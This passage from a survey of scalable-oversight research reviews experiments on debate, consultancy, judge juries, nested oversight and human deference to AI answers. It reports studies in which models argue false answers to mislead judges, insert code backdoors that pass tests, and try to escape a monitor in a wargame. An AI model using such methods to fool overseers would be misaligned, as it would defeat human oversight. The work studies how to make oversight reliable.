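or about 47.5% to 67.7%. This includes 50%. Someone who tossed a coin 92 times would get 53 or more heads about 9% of the time.

Two other groups provide firmer evidence. They judged the same kind of debates and then discussed them with others. Before any discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105. Across all 324 people in the three groups, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6% (interval about 53% to 64%). Debate seems to lift people above chance, but they still get about two in five questions wrong, and the typical gain is closer to 10 points than 16.

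In the consultancy group of 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The main debate group finished 8.9 points more accurate, but with groups this small, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points. So the experiment is stronger evidence that debate helps people than that debate helps them more than consultancy does.

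Another 89 people read a debate on one point and then answered a question about a different point in the same area. They were right 58.4% of the time. They may have learned something general about the topic, but this result is also compatible with guessing.

These judges did far worse than the ones who reached 88% on hidden stories, probably because they had no way to check the claims. They read two confident accounts with no verified quotes and were told not to look anything up. Some questions may also have been unclear, since Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. The supposedly false statement about supersonic flight is arguably half true, since the US government paid for work on a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971.

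The researchers also ran the debates past AI models weaker than the debaters, with mixed results: some models became more accurate and others less.

### Juries of judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges might do better than one. They sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate, then counted their votes. The majority vote was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figure was 65.3%, up from 45.8%. Both gains are statistically significant (p = 0.028). But weighted voting may not be any better than a simple majority, because after the debate it was right in only two more groups (47 instead of 45).

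If three judges make independent decisions and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 58.6%, the overall accuracy of the 324 individuals after a debate, the formula gives 62.8%, almost exactly what majority voting achieved. Under the same formula, a jury is less accurate than its members when p is below 50%. Voting can't correct a mistake that most judges share, as with the misread 7s in the list of numbers. Groups in which most people had started with the false general belief were right only 41.7% of the time after a majority vote, compared with 83.3% for groups in which most had started with the true one.

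Letting the judges talk to one another did not make them more accurate. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other people discussed the debate with two AI judges, one on each side. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three people out of 105, which is well within chance.

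### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

In all of these consultancies, the consultant had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case for training from human feedback, and they acknowledge that a model trained this way may well be right more than half the time. The even split also means that a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right only half the time. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, the same judge would be 90% accurate without evaluating any arguments.

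But the even split affects how good consultancy looks next to debate. Let r be the share of cases in which the consultant argues for the right answer, a the judge's accuracy in those cases, and b the judge's accuracy in the others. Overall accuracy is then

r · a + (1 − r) · b.

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right in 183 of the 218 sessions with a correct consultant, so a is 84%. They were right in 86 of the 230 sessions with an incorrect one, so b is 37%. The formula gives an accuracy of 61% when r is 50% and 79% when r is 90%. Debate accuracy stays at 70% because there is always one debater on each side. By this measure, consultancy is more accurate than debate when the consultant is right more than about 70% of the time.

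In 2023, human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time when they argued for a false answer. Since overall accuracy was 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants. Consultancy would therefore match debate's 84% accuracy if consultants argued for the correct answer about 86% of the time.

The even split doesn't always favor debate. When GPT-4 was the consultant in 2023, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 74% when it argued for a true one. It defended false answers so badly that people noticed, so judges would have been less accurate if it had usually argued for the true answer. Two years later, GPT-4o was much more convincing, and judges ended up with the false answer in 63% of the sessions where it argued for one.

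The comparison matters outside the laboratory because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out. The experiments show what such a person does when the model is told to defend a false answer, but not how accurate the person would be in open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it believes. In that setting, the person's own biases may cause different kinds of errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias*.

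### What an average accuracy hides

An overseer usually cares more about some mistakes than others. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers and 900 of them are right. Suppose also that people judge these answers exactly as they judged the COVID-19 claims, and that debate is equally accurate whichever answer the system started with. The results would be:

| Procedure | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | Right answers rejected, out of 900 |
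|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 90% | 100 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 79% | 63 | 145 |
| Debate | 70% | 30 | 269 |

Accepting every answer gives the best overall accuracy of the three procedures, but it lets every mistake through. Debate lets the fewest through, despite having the worst overall accuracy. Accepting everything is sensible for movie recommendations. Debate is the best of the three for deciding whether an AI system is safe to release, though it still approves 30 wrong answers out of 100. Consultancy would probably do worse than it does in the table, because people used to a reliable consultant would be less suspicious.

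Few of the experiments with people report the two kinds of error separately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does, but it used AI judges. In several of its pairings of models, most of the errors after a debate were wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

Overall accuracy also counts a hesitant mistake and a confident one as the same. Michael and colleagues had judges state probabilities, and scored each judge by

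log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. One who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores −6.6 or worse. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies with people. Judges in those consultancies picked the right answer 74% of the time, yet they would have scored better by saying 50% and going home. Their long sessions cost them some points, and being too sure when they were wrong cost them more.

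Rahman and colleagues found something similar with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better.

Acting only on confident judgments improves accuracy, but how much depends on the task. In the experiment with AI debaters and hidden stories, discarding judgments with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% and kept 65% of the questions. In the debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. On unfamiliar science, only 28% of judges put their confidence at 85 or more, and they were right 75% of the time.

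The debaters in these experiments also didn't choose which falsehoods to defend, so, as Carro and colleagues note, the results describe average cases rather than worst ones. Suppose judges are right on 88 questions out of 100. If they have a 12% chance of error on each question, an AI system can't do much to improve its odds of misleading them. But if they are always right about 88 of the questions and always wrong about the other 12, a system that worked out which 12 they were could mislead them every time. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so an overseer worried about deliberate deception needs to know which one applies.

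### The gap the judges had to cross

The hidden stories created only an information gap. Carro and colleagues say their own experiment tests a broader gap in capability, since Claude Opus 4.5 knows more than the judges and may argue better. That is partly right, but on the question about supersonic flights the judges mainly lacked information, since most of them could probably have settled it with a few minutes of searching. The COVID-19 claims come closer to testing an ability gap, because people without scientific training may misread a journal article even with it in front of them.

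A full ability gap would involve questions such as whether an experiment shows that a model is honest. Researchers have mostly studied such gaps with AI judges, for example on mathematics and coding in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

The debates with human judges were also much less structured than the ones the theorems describe. The debaters wrote ordinary prose and did not have to split a claim into smaller ones until a single disputed step remained. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this less structured format.

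The experiments with human judges compare as follows:

| Experiment | Type of gap | Could the judge have answered with full access? | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Information: too little time to read the story | Yes | No gain from the arguments | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Information: hidden story | Yes, about 92.5% of the time | 84% | 74% |
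| Khan and colleagues | Information: hidden story | Yes, about 89% of the time or more | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Information, with some ability gap: scientific claims | Often, if they could interpret the research | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate group | Mostly information: unfamiliar facts | Probably, by looking them up | 58% | 49% |

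## Whether AI help keeps working as the ability gap grows

The people who judged AI debates mostly lacked information, but overseeing much more capable systems involves a gap in ability. As that gap grows, AI help could gradually become less useful, with each new generation of AI getting a few more mistakes past the judge. Better assistants or more checking could then make up some of the loss. Alternatively, the gap could reach a size beyond which no help lets the judge tell sound work from unsound work. An experiment that covers a small range of abilities can measure a gradual decline without showing whether such a limit exists at larger gaps.

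### Models in place of people

To measure the effect of the ability gap directly, researchers would need people to judge AI systems that are more capable than they are by many different known amounts. But researchers can't adjust a person's ability, and they may have no answer key where an AI system outperforms every human expert. So they use a weak AI model in place of the person and have it judge a stronger model on questions with known answers. Models are also cheap enough to use in large numbers of trials. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* rests on more than 75,000 decisions by models, about 150 times as many as by people.

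These experiments can show that a procedure helps some weak judge across some ability gap, but not that it would help a person, because models and people make different mistakes. The same debates that made people more accurate did little to improve the accuracy of most of the models. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) reports systematic differences between people's and models' judgments of more than 600 debate speeches. A weak model has probably learned from much the same text as the strong one, so it may follow the strong model's reasoning more easily than a person would, or miss the same errors. A person, though, can spend a week on one question and ask a colleague.

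### Debate compared with answering alone

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued and four models judged. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues thought this probably made consultancy easy to beat.

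A harder test is whether debate beats a judge who answers alone. It did so on tasks where the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters had read, except with the weakest judge. Letting the judge read the article worked better still. On the text tasks with nothing withheld, where the gap was one of ability, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
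| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

One explanation is that the weakest judge couldn't use the arguments and the strongest had nothing to gain from copies of itself. That leaves two judges in the range where debate might help, and only one of them clearly benefited. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions rather than judge debates.

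They also tested open consultancy, which the experiments with human judges had left out. On the text tasks where nothing was withheld from the judge, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges were about equally convinced by the consultant whether it was right or wrong, so their approval was a poor guide to which answers were right. In a version of debate where one debater chose which answer to defend and the other had to oppose it, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

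### Four oversight games

Four judges are too few to show how oversight changes with ability. Engels and colleagues used 14 models, nearly all of which played both sides of four games. They called the overseer the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini. They rated each model separately in each role, since a model that is good at catching deception may not be equally good at deceiving.

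In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them. In the debate game, a judge has to pick the right answer after three rounds of argument. In the backdoor game, the Houdini alters a working program so it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output for one secret input, and the Guard has to spot the change. In the wargame, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides who won.

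Engels and colleagues then plotted each game rating against the model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They expected a model's rating E in a game to depend on its general ability g as follows:

E(g) = E₁ when g is at most g₁,

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂,

E(g) = E₂ when g is at least g₂.

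Below g₁ a model is too weak to play properly. Between the two points, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Above g₂ there is nothing left to gain. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. In the oversight games, the value of α for each side mattered most:

| Game | How ratings change with general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
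|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Attackers improve much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks far better than the others partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games.

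The backdoor result is less alarming than its slope suggests. Even the strongest attackers beat the weakest overseers only about half the time. Stronger attackers did better because more of their backdoors worked, but the working ones were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. Engels and colleagues also say these backdoors were often obvious to humans.

The estimates in the last column are extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. To get figures for a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines, assuming that neither side's improvement would level off and that the overseers would use the best available chain of intermediate systems.

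### Overseeing in steps

In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger system becomes trusted and oversees the next. Each overseer faces a small ability gap, but every step has to succeed.

Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, n the number of steps, and A the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general ability. In the simplest case, a point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. Each overseer is Δ/n points behind in general ability, so its lead in the game is A − Δ/n, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

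(1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))^(−n).

In one of the examples that Engels and colleagues use, Δ is 500 and A is 200:

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | −50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | +33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |

Two steps are best here, but they improve the odds only slightly. A third step adds more risk of failure than the smaller gaps remove.

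Nesting helps much more when the game strongly favors the overseer. When A, the overseer's advantage in the game, is zero, nesting makes oversight less likely to succeed. Across a gap of 400 points, oversight then succeeds 9.1% of the time with one step, 5.8% with two and 1.7% with four. However small the steps are, the overseer has a slightly less than even chance of winning each one and has to win them all. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when A is zero.

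If the first overseer is a person, their rating stays fixed while AI systems keep improving, so the total gap grows and the chain needs more steps. With the same advantage of 200 points and steps of 250 points, the chance of success is 18.4% for a gap of 500 points, 3.4% for a gap of 1,000 and 0.1% for a gap of 2,000. In a game where overseers improve faster than the systems they oversee, later steps become safer, and the chance of success may level off instead. But no chain can be more reliable than its first step, which depends on the person. Nobody has measured a person's rating in any of these games.

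In a post about their results, Engels and colleagues say that the chance of success falls quickly to zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points. In the paper, however, the success rate for debate levels off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. They conclude that researchers should look for games that favor the overseer more. If oversight had to succeed repeatedly and one failure were permanent, it would need to be very reliable. With a 1% chance of failure each time, people would have about an even chance of still being in control after 69 rounds.

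The model of nested oversight also omits the difficult task of turning the stronger system into a trusted overseer. It assumes that beating the system in a game is enough, but losing a round of Mafia doesn't make a system trustworthy. Engels and colleagues tested each step on its own, so they don't know whether errors would build up along a chain. Their Houdinis also tried to deceive only because a prompt told them to.

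### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses newer models to examine what makes help useful, which ratings don't show because they measure only how often overseers succeed. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, answers a question. Another copy, the critic, decides for itself whether the answer is right and explains why. A weaker judge then accepts or rejects the answer. The baseline, open consultancy, has no critic.

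The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out how to transform a colored grid. Judges could see each problem and answer in full. They earned a score called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything does badly. The table also gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own:

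| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
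| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. The gap in problem-solving doesn't explain which pairs benefited, since the gap was about nine points both for the larger Qwen pair, which did, and for the gpt-oss pair, which didn't. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also did less checking once they had a critic's opinion to read.

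*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case in which a critic helped a judge reject a faulty program. The program had to build a tree of n points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number s. It rejected a request only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so a tree with three points can't have a total of 3. The judge had accepted the program when judging alone, but after the critic's objection it confirmed that the minimum for three points was 5 and rejected the program.

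In the other problem, a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, though the program had no such rule, and confidently accepted the program. A person who read only the judge's explanation would have thought the judge had checked the objection.

A wider ability gap gives the critic more to offer, because a critic that is no better than the judge has nothing to add. But it can also make the critic's objections harder for the judge to check. In the pair with the widest gap, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 13% of the puzzles but still benefited from the critic's help, probably because finding one inconsistency in a grid is much easier than solving the puzzle.

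Where debate helped, the arguments after the critic's first message added almost nothing. Judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases as judges who saw the whole debate. These debates therefore gained almost nothing from repeatedly narrowing the dispute, which is what makes debate powerful in theory.

Elasky and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from five pairs of models. The larger Qwen pair's gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, shrinking from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler version. Nobody knows yet whether the same conditions apply to research plans, where the critic may have no short counterexample.

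A judge who checks claims can also do worse than one who doesn't. In a small experiment with debates about invented countries, the debaters had descriptions of the countries. The judge didn't, but it could ask another model that did yes-or-no questions. When the judge asked no questions, the dishonest debater fooled a 70-billion-parameter judge in 1.9% of 318 debates and an 8-billion-parameter judge in 18.6%. With two questions, these figures rose to 9.4% and 26.1%. With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

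The larger judge often went wrong because the model answering its questions called a true statement false, which is a fault in that model and not in debate. The smaller judge usually asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater more. People could make the same mistake if they have time to check only a few claims.

### Mediation instead of debate

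If a weak judge can't settle an argument between experts, the experts could try to settle it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed this idea from human mediation. They took 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each round, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step behind their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker model gave the final answer. Average accuracy was as follows:

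| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

In every case, one of the two models was right, so a judge who picked between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better. Disagreement resolution did better, but the stronger model in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time on average before any discussion, so a judge who knew which model was usually better could have been slightly more accurate by always choosing its answer. For one of the two pairs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, two separate consultants also worked better (59.3%) than disagreement resolution (56.5%).

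The models nearly always ended up agreeing, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues count it as an advantage that accuracy depends so little on the judge, and a widening ability gap would do little harm when the judge decides so little. But the procedure is then closer to handing the judging to AI systems than to helping a person judge. The judge gave no protection when both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. They also assume that the models are generally honest, and two dishonest models could agree on a false answer.

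### A slope or a ceiling

Under the formula that Engels and colleagues use with their measured ratings, an overseer's chance of winning shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so the formula can't identify a gap at which help stops working altogether. The mixed results from 2024 don't show such a limit either, because the judges who gained nothing may have needed only better training.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence of a gradual decline. In the study, 15 models checked one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. As the model giving the answers got stronger, checkers caught a smaller share of its mistakes and became only slightly better at recognizing its correct answers.

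Some of their other results are more consistent with a ceiling. On the hardest problems, checkers didn't do much better until their ability passed a threshold. When answers came from strong models, or problems were very hard or very easy, GPT-4o was sometimes hardly more useful as a checker than a much smaller model, because neither helped much. The two judges who checked less when they had a critic may also have been below some minimum ability. A person's ability stays roughly fixed as the work gets harder, so if the minimum rises with difficulty, it would eventually become a ceiling for that person. But these thresholds come from particular models and tasks, and a better explanation or a simpler objection might lower them.

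*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* gives a mathematical argument for a different kind of ceiling. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers a stack of supervisors in which each sees only what the previous one passes on. If Oᵢ is what supervisor i sees, then

Oᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(Oᵢ)

for some fixed function fᵢ, so later supervisors never have more information than earlier ones. If the first supervisor's view is the same whether a claim is true or false, no number of further supervisors can tell the difference.

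This limit applies to a person who reads only the last report in a chain of AI reviewers. Good reviewers can still help, because a short explanation may let a person use information that was already there but too hard to find. The limit disappears if a supervisor can get new evidence, for example by running the code, repeating an experiment or questioning the original system.

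## Whether assisted people judge or defer

A person who signs off on an AI system's work usually knows what the system recommends and that it tends to be right. AI help can make this person more accurate in two ways. It can help them judge whether the recommendation is sound, or they can defer, which means accepting the recommendation because the AI gave it, without assessing it independently. Both raise accuracy when the system is better at the task than the person, but only judging catches the system's mistakes.

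Two well-known biases encourage deference. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to overlook signs that it isn't, so a person may not check the answer at all. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes, so even a long check may leave a person more certain of a wrong answer.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study oversight before AI systems surpass the experts. Researchers pick a task on which a model's ability is sandwiched between that of ordinary people and that of specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who check how well they did once they are satisfied. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good research and a lot of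 nonsense. They are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that specialists can check their work afterwards.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need specialists, and participants could only chat with the model. One group answered specialized exam questions from a test called MMLU. Another had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 words, from a test called QuALITY. Average accuracy was as follows:

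| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expert humans (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the model alone or people alone. Participants thought careful questioning had helped, such as asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, or restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself.

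The experiment had only five people per task, and in each group the researchers left out one person who had beaten the model without help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do when overseeing a system that knows more than any expert. On the exam questions, access to the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. Bowman and colleagues said participants sometimes believed confident false claims and the method wasn't reliable enough for high-stakes use.

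### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found little sign that questioning the model had helped people with the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly (p = 0.013), and they did best when they sent none. They were also less accurate when they restarted the conversation. The same patterns appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

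This doesn't show that questioning did harm, since hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But it fits a simple rule: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability p on the rest, the team's accuracy is

k + (1 − k)p.

With k = 0.3 and p = 0.75, this is

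0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5%.

If the model were equally accurate on all the questions, it would score 75% alone. A person who guessed between two options whenever they didn't know the answer would score 65%. The team beats both, but the person catches none of the model's errors on the 70% of questions they can't answer, so the team still gives 175 wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

The team's advantage over the model alone is k(1 − p). It shrinks as the questions get harder for the person and also as the model improves:

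| Share of answers the person knows | Team's accuracy if the model is right 75% of the time | Team's accuracy if the model is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 77.5% | 95.5% |
| 1% | 75.25% | 95.05% |
| 0% | 75% | 95% |

In the last row the person is a rubber stamp.

The rule can account for nearly all of the 2022 result on exam questions. Each question had four options, so people who scored 57.2% alone would have known about 43% of the answers if they guessed the rest. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If people kept the answers they knew and took the model's answers on the rest, they would score 75.6%, and the real teams scored 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, because people don't know exactly which answers they know, and the model probably found the same questions easy. Still, the teams could have scored this well without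 evaluating any arguments.

On the story questions, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. The same calculation gives 72.0%, almost five points less than the teams scored. People asked the model for quotes and searched the story for them, which is a real check. But they could do this because they faced only an information gap and had the text in front of them.

### Checking a model that is usually right

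Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model, GPT-3.5, answered three of the four correctly. People answered each question alone, discussed it with the model and then answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before the discussion.

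Participants working alone were 55% accurate. With assistance, accuracy rose to 69% among those who hadn't read the arguments and 73% among those who had, compared with 75% for the model. The first group did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003), but the second did not (p = 0.37). Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

But people didn't just copy the model. Of the 192 questions it originally got wrong, they got 72 right. In 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues note that this kind of questioning might not work on a competent deceiver, or on a model whose false beliefs are consistent.

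These figures imply that the model's original answer was right about 80% of the time when people ended up agreeing with it and about 59% of the time when they didn't. Their verdicts therefore gave some information about whether the model was right, which means they weren't simply deferring to it. But the model was still right more often than not when people overruled it, so overruling it lowered their accuracy. Such disagreements would be more useful as reasons to investigate further than as final decisions.

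Reading arguments for both options made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result is encouraging for supporters of debate.

The second experiment gave people internet access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same four subjects, for at least $17.50 a question. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received six points to look into, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

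People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason the list didn't help may be its poor quality. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

The online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "AI answer aligned with my research."

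Finding no contradiction is a reason to become a little more confident. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and their research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing wrong, their confidence should rise to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%.

The mistake is to treat such a weak search as strong evidence. People's confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research had some value, but on average it didn't lower their confidence in the wrong answers.

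Another ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and hindered strong ones. Recchia and colleagues also caution that expert judges, or stronger methods such as debate over several rounds, might give better results.

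### How people do when the AI is wrong

The same difficulty appears in a much larger body of research, most of it on older AI systems. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

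The outcome depended on who was better at the task. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments included a task of each kind, both with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own accuracy. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. People overseeing a more capable system are, like those judging the hotel reviews, worse at the task than the AI.

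Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. They used 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, with reasons, or worked through smaller questions that Google's Gemini had prepared and mostly filled in. Their accuracy was as follows:

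| Kind of help | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 37% | 62.5% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 84% | 21% | 61.7% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36% | 62.5% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 89% | 22% | 64.5% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy by two points, but on the questions Gemini got wrong, people were right only 22% of the time with its help, compared with 36% without it. On one set of detailed plans for AI agents, people recognized 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 84.9% with help from Gemini, and 81.2% with help from Sonnet.

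Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its other suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't following its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing explanation. Shi and colleagues note that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the differences.

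An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

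### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer may compare the two instead of starting from the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 final-year medical students and 30 practicing physicians. The participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing.

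The AI in fact got steadily worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, then on six, five and none of the next three sets of ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten.

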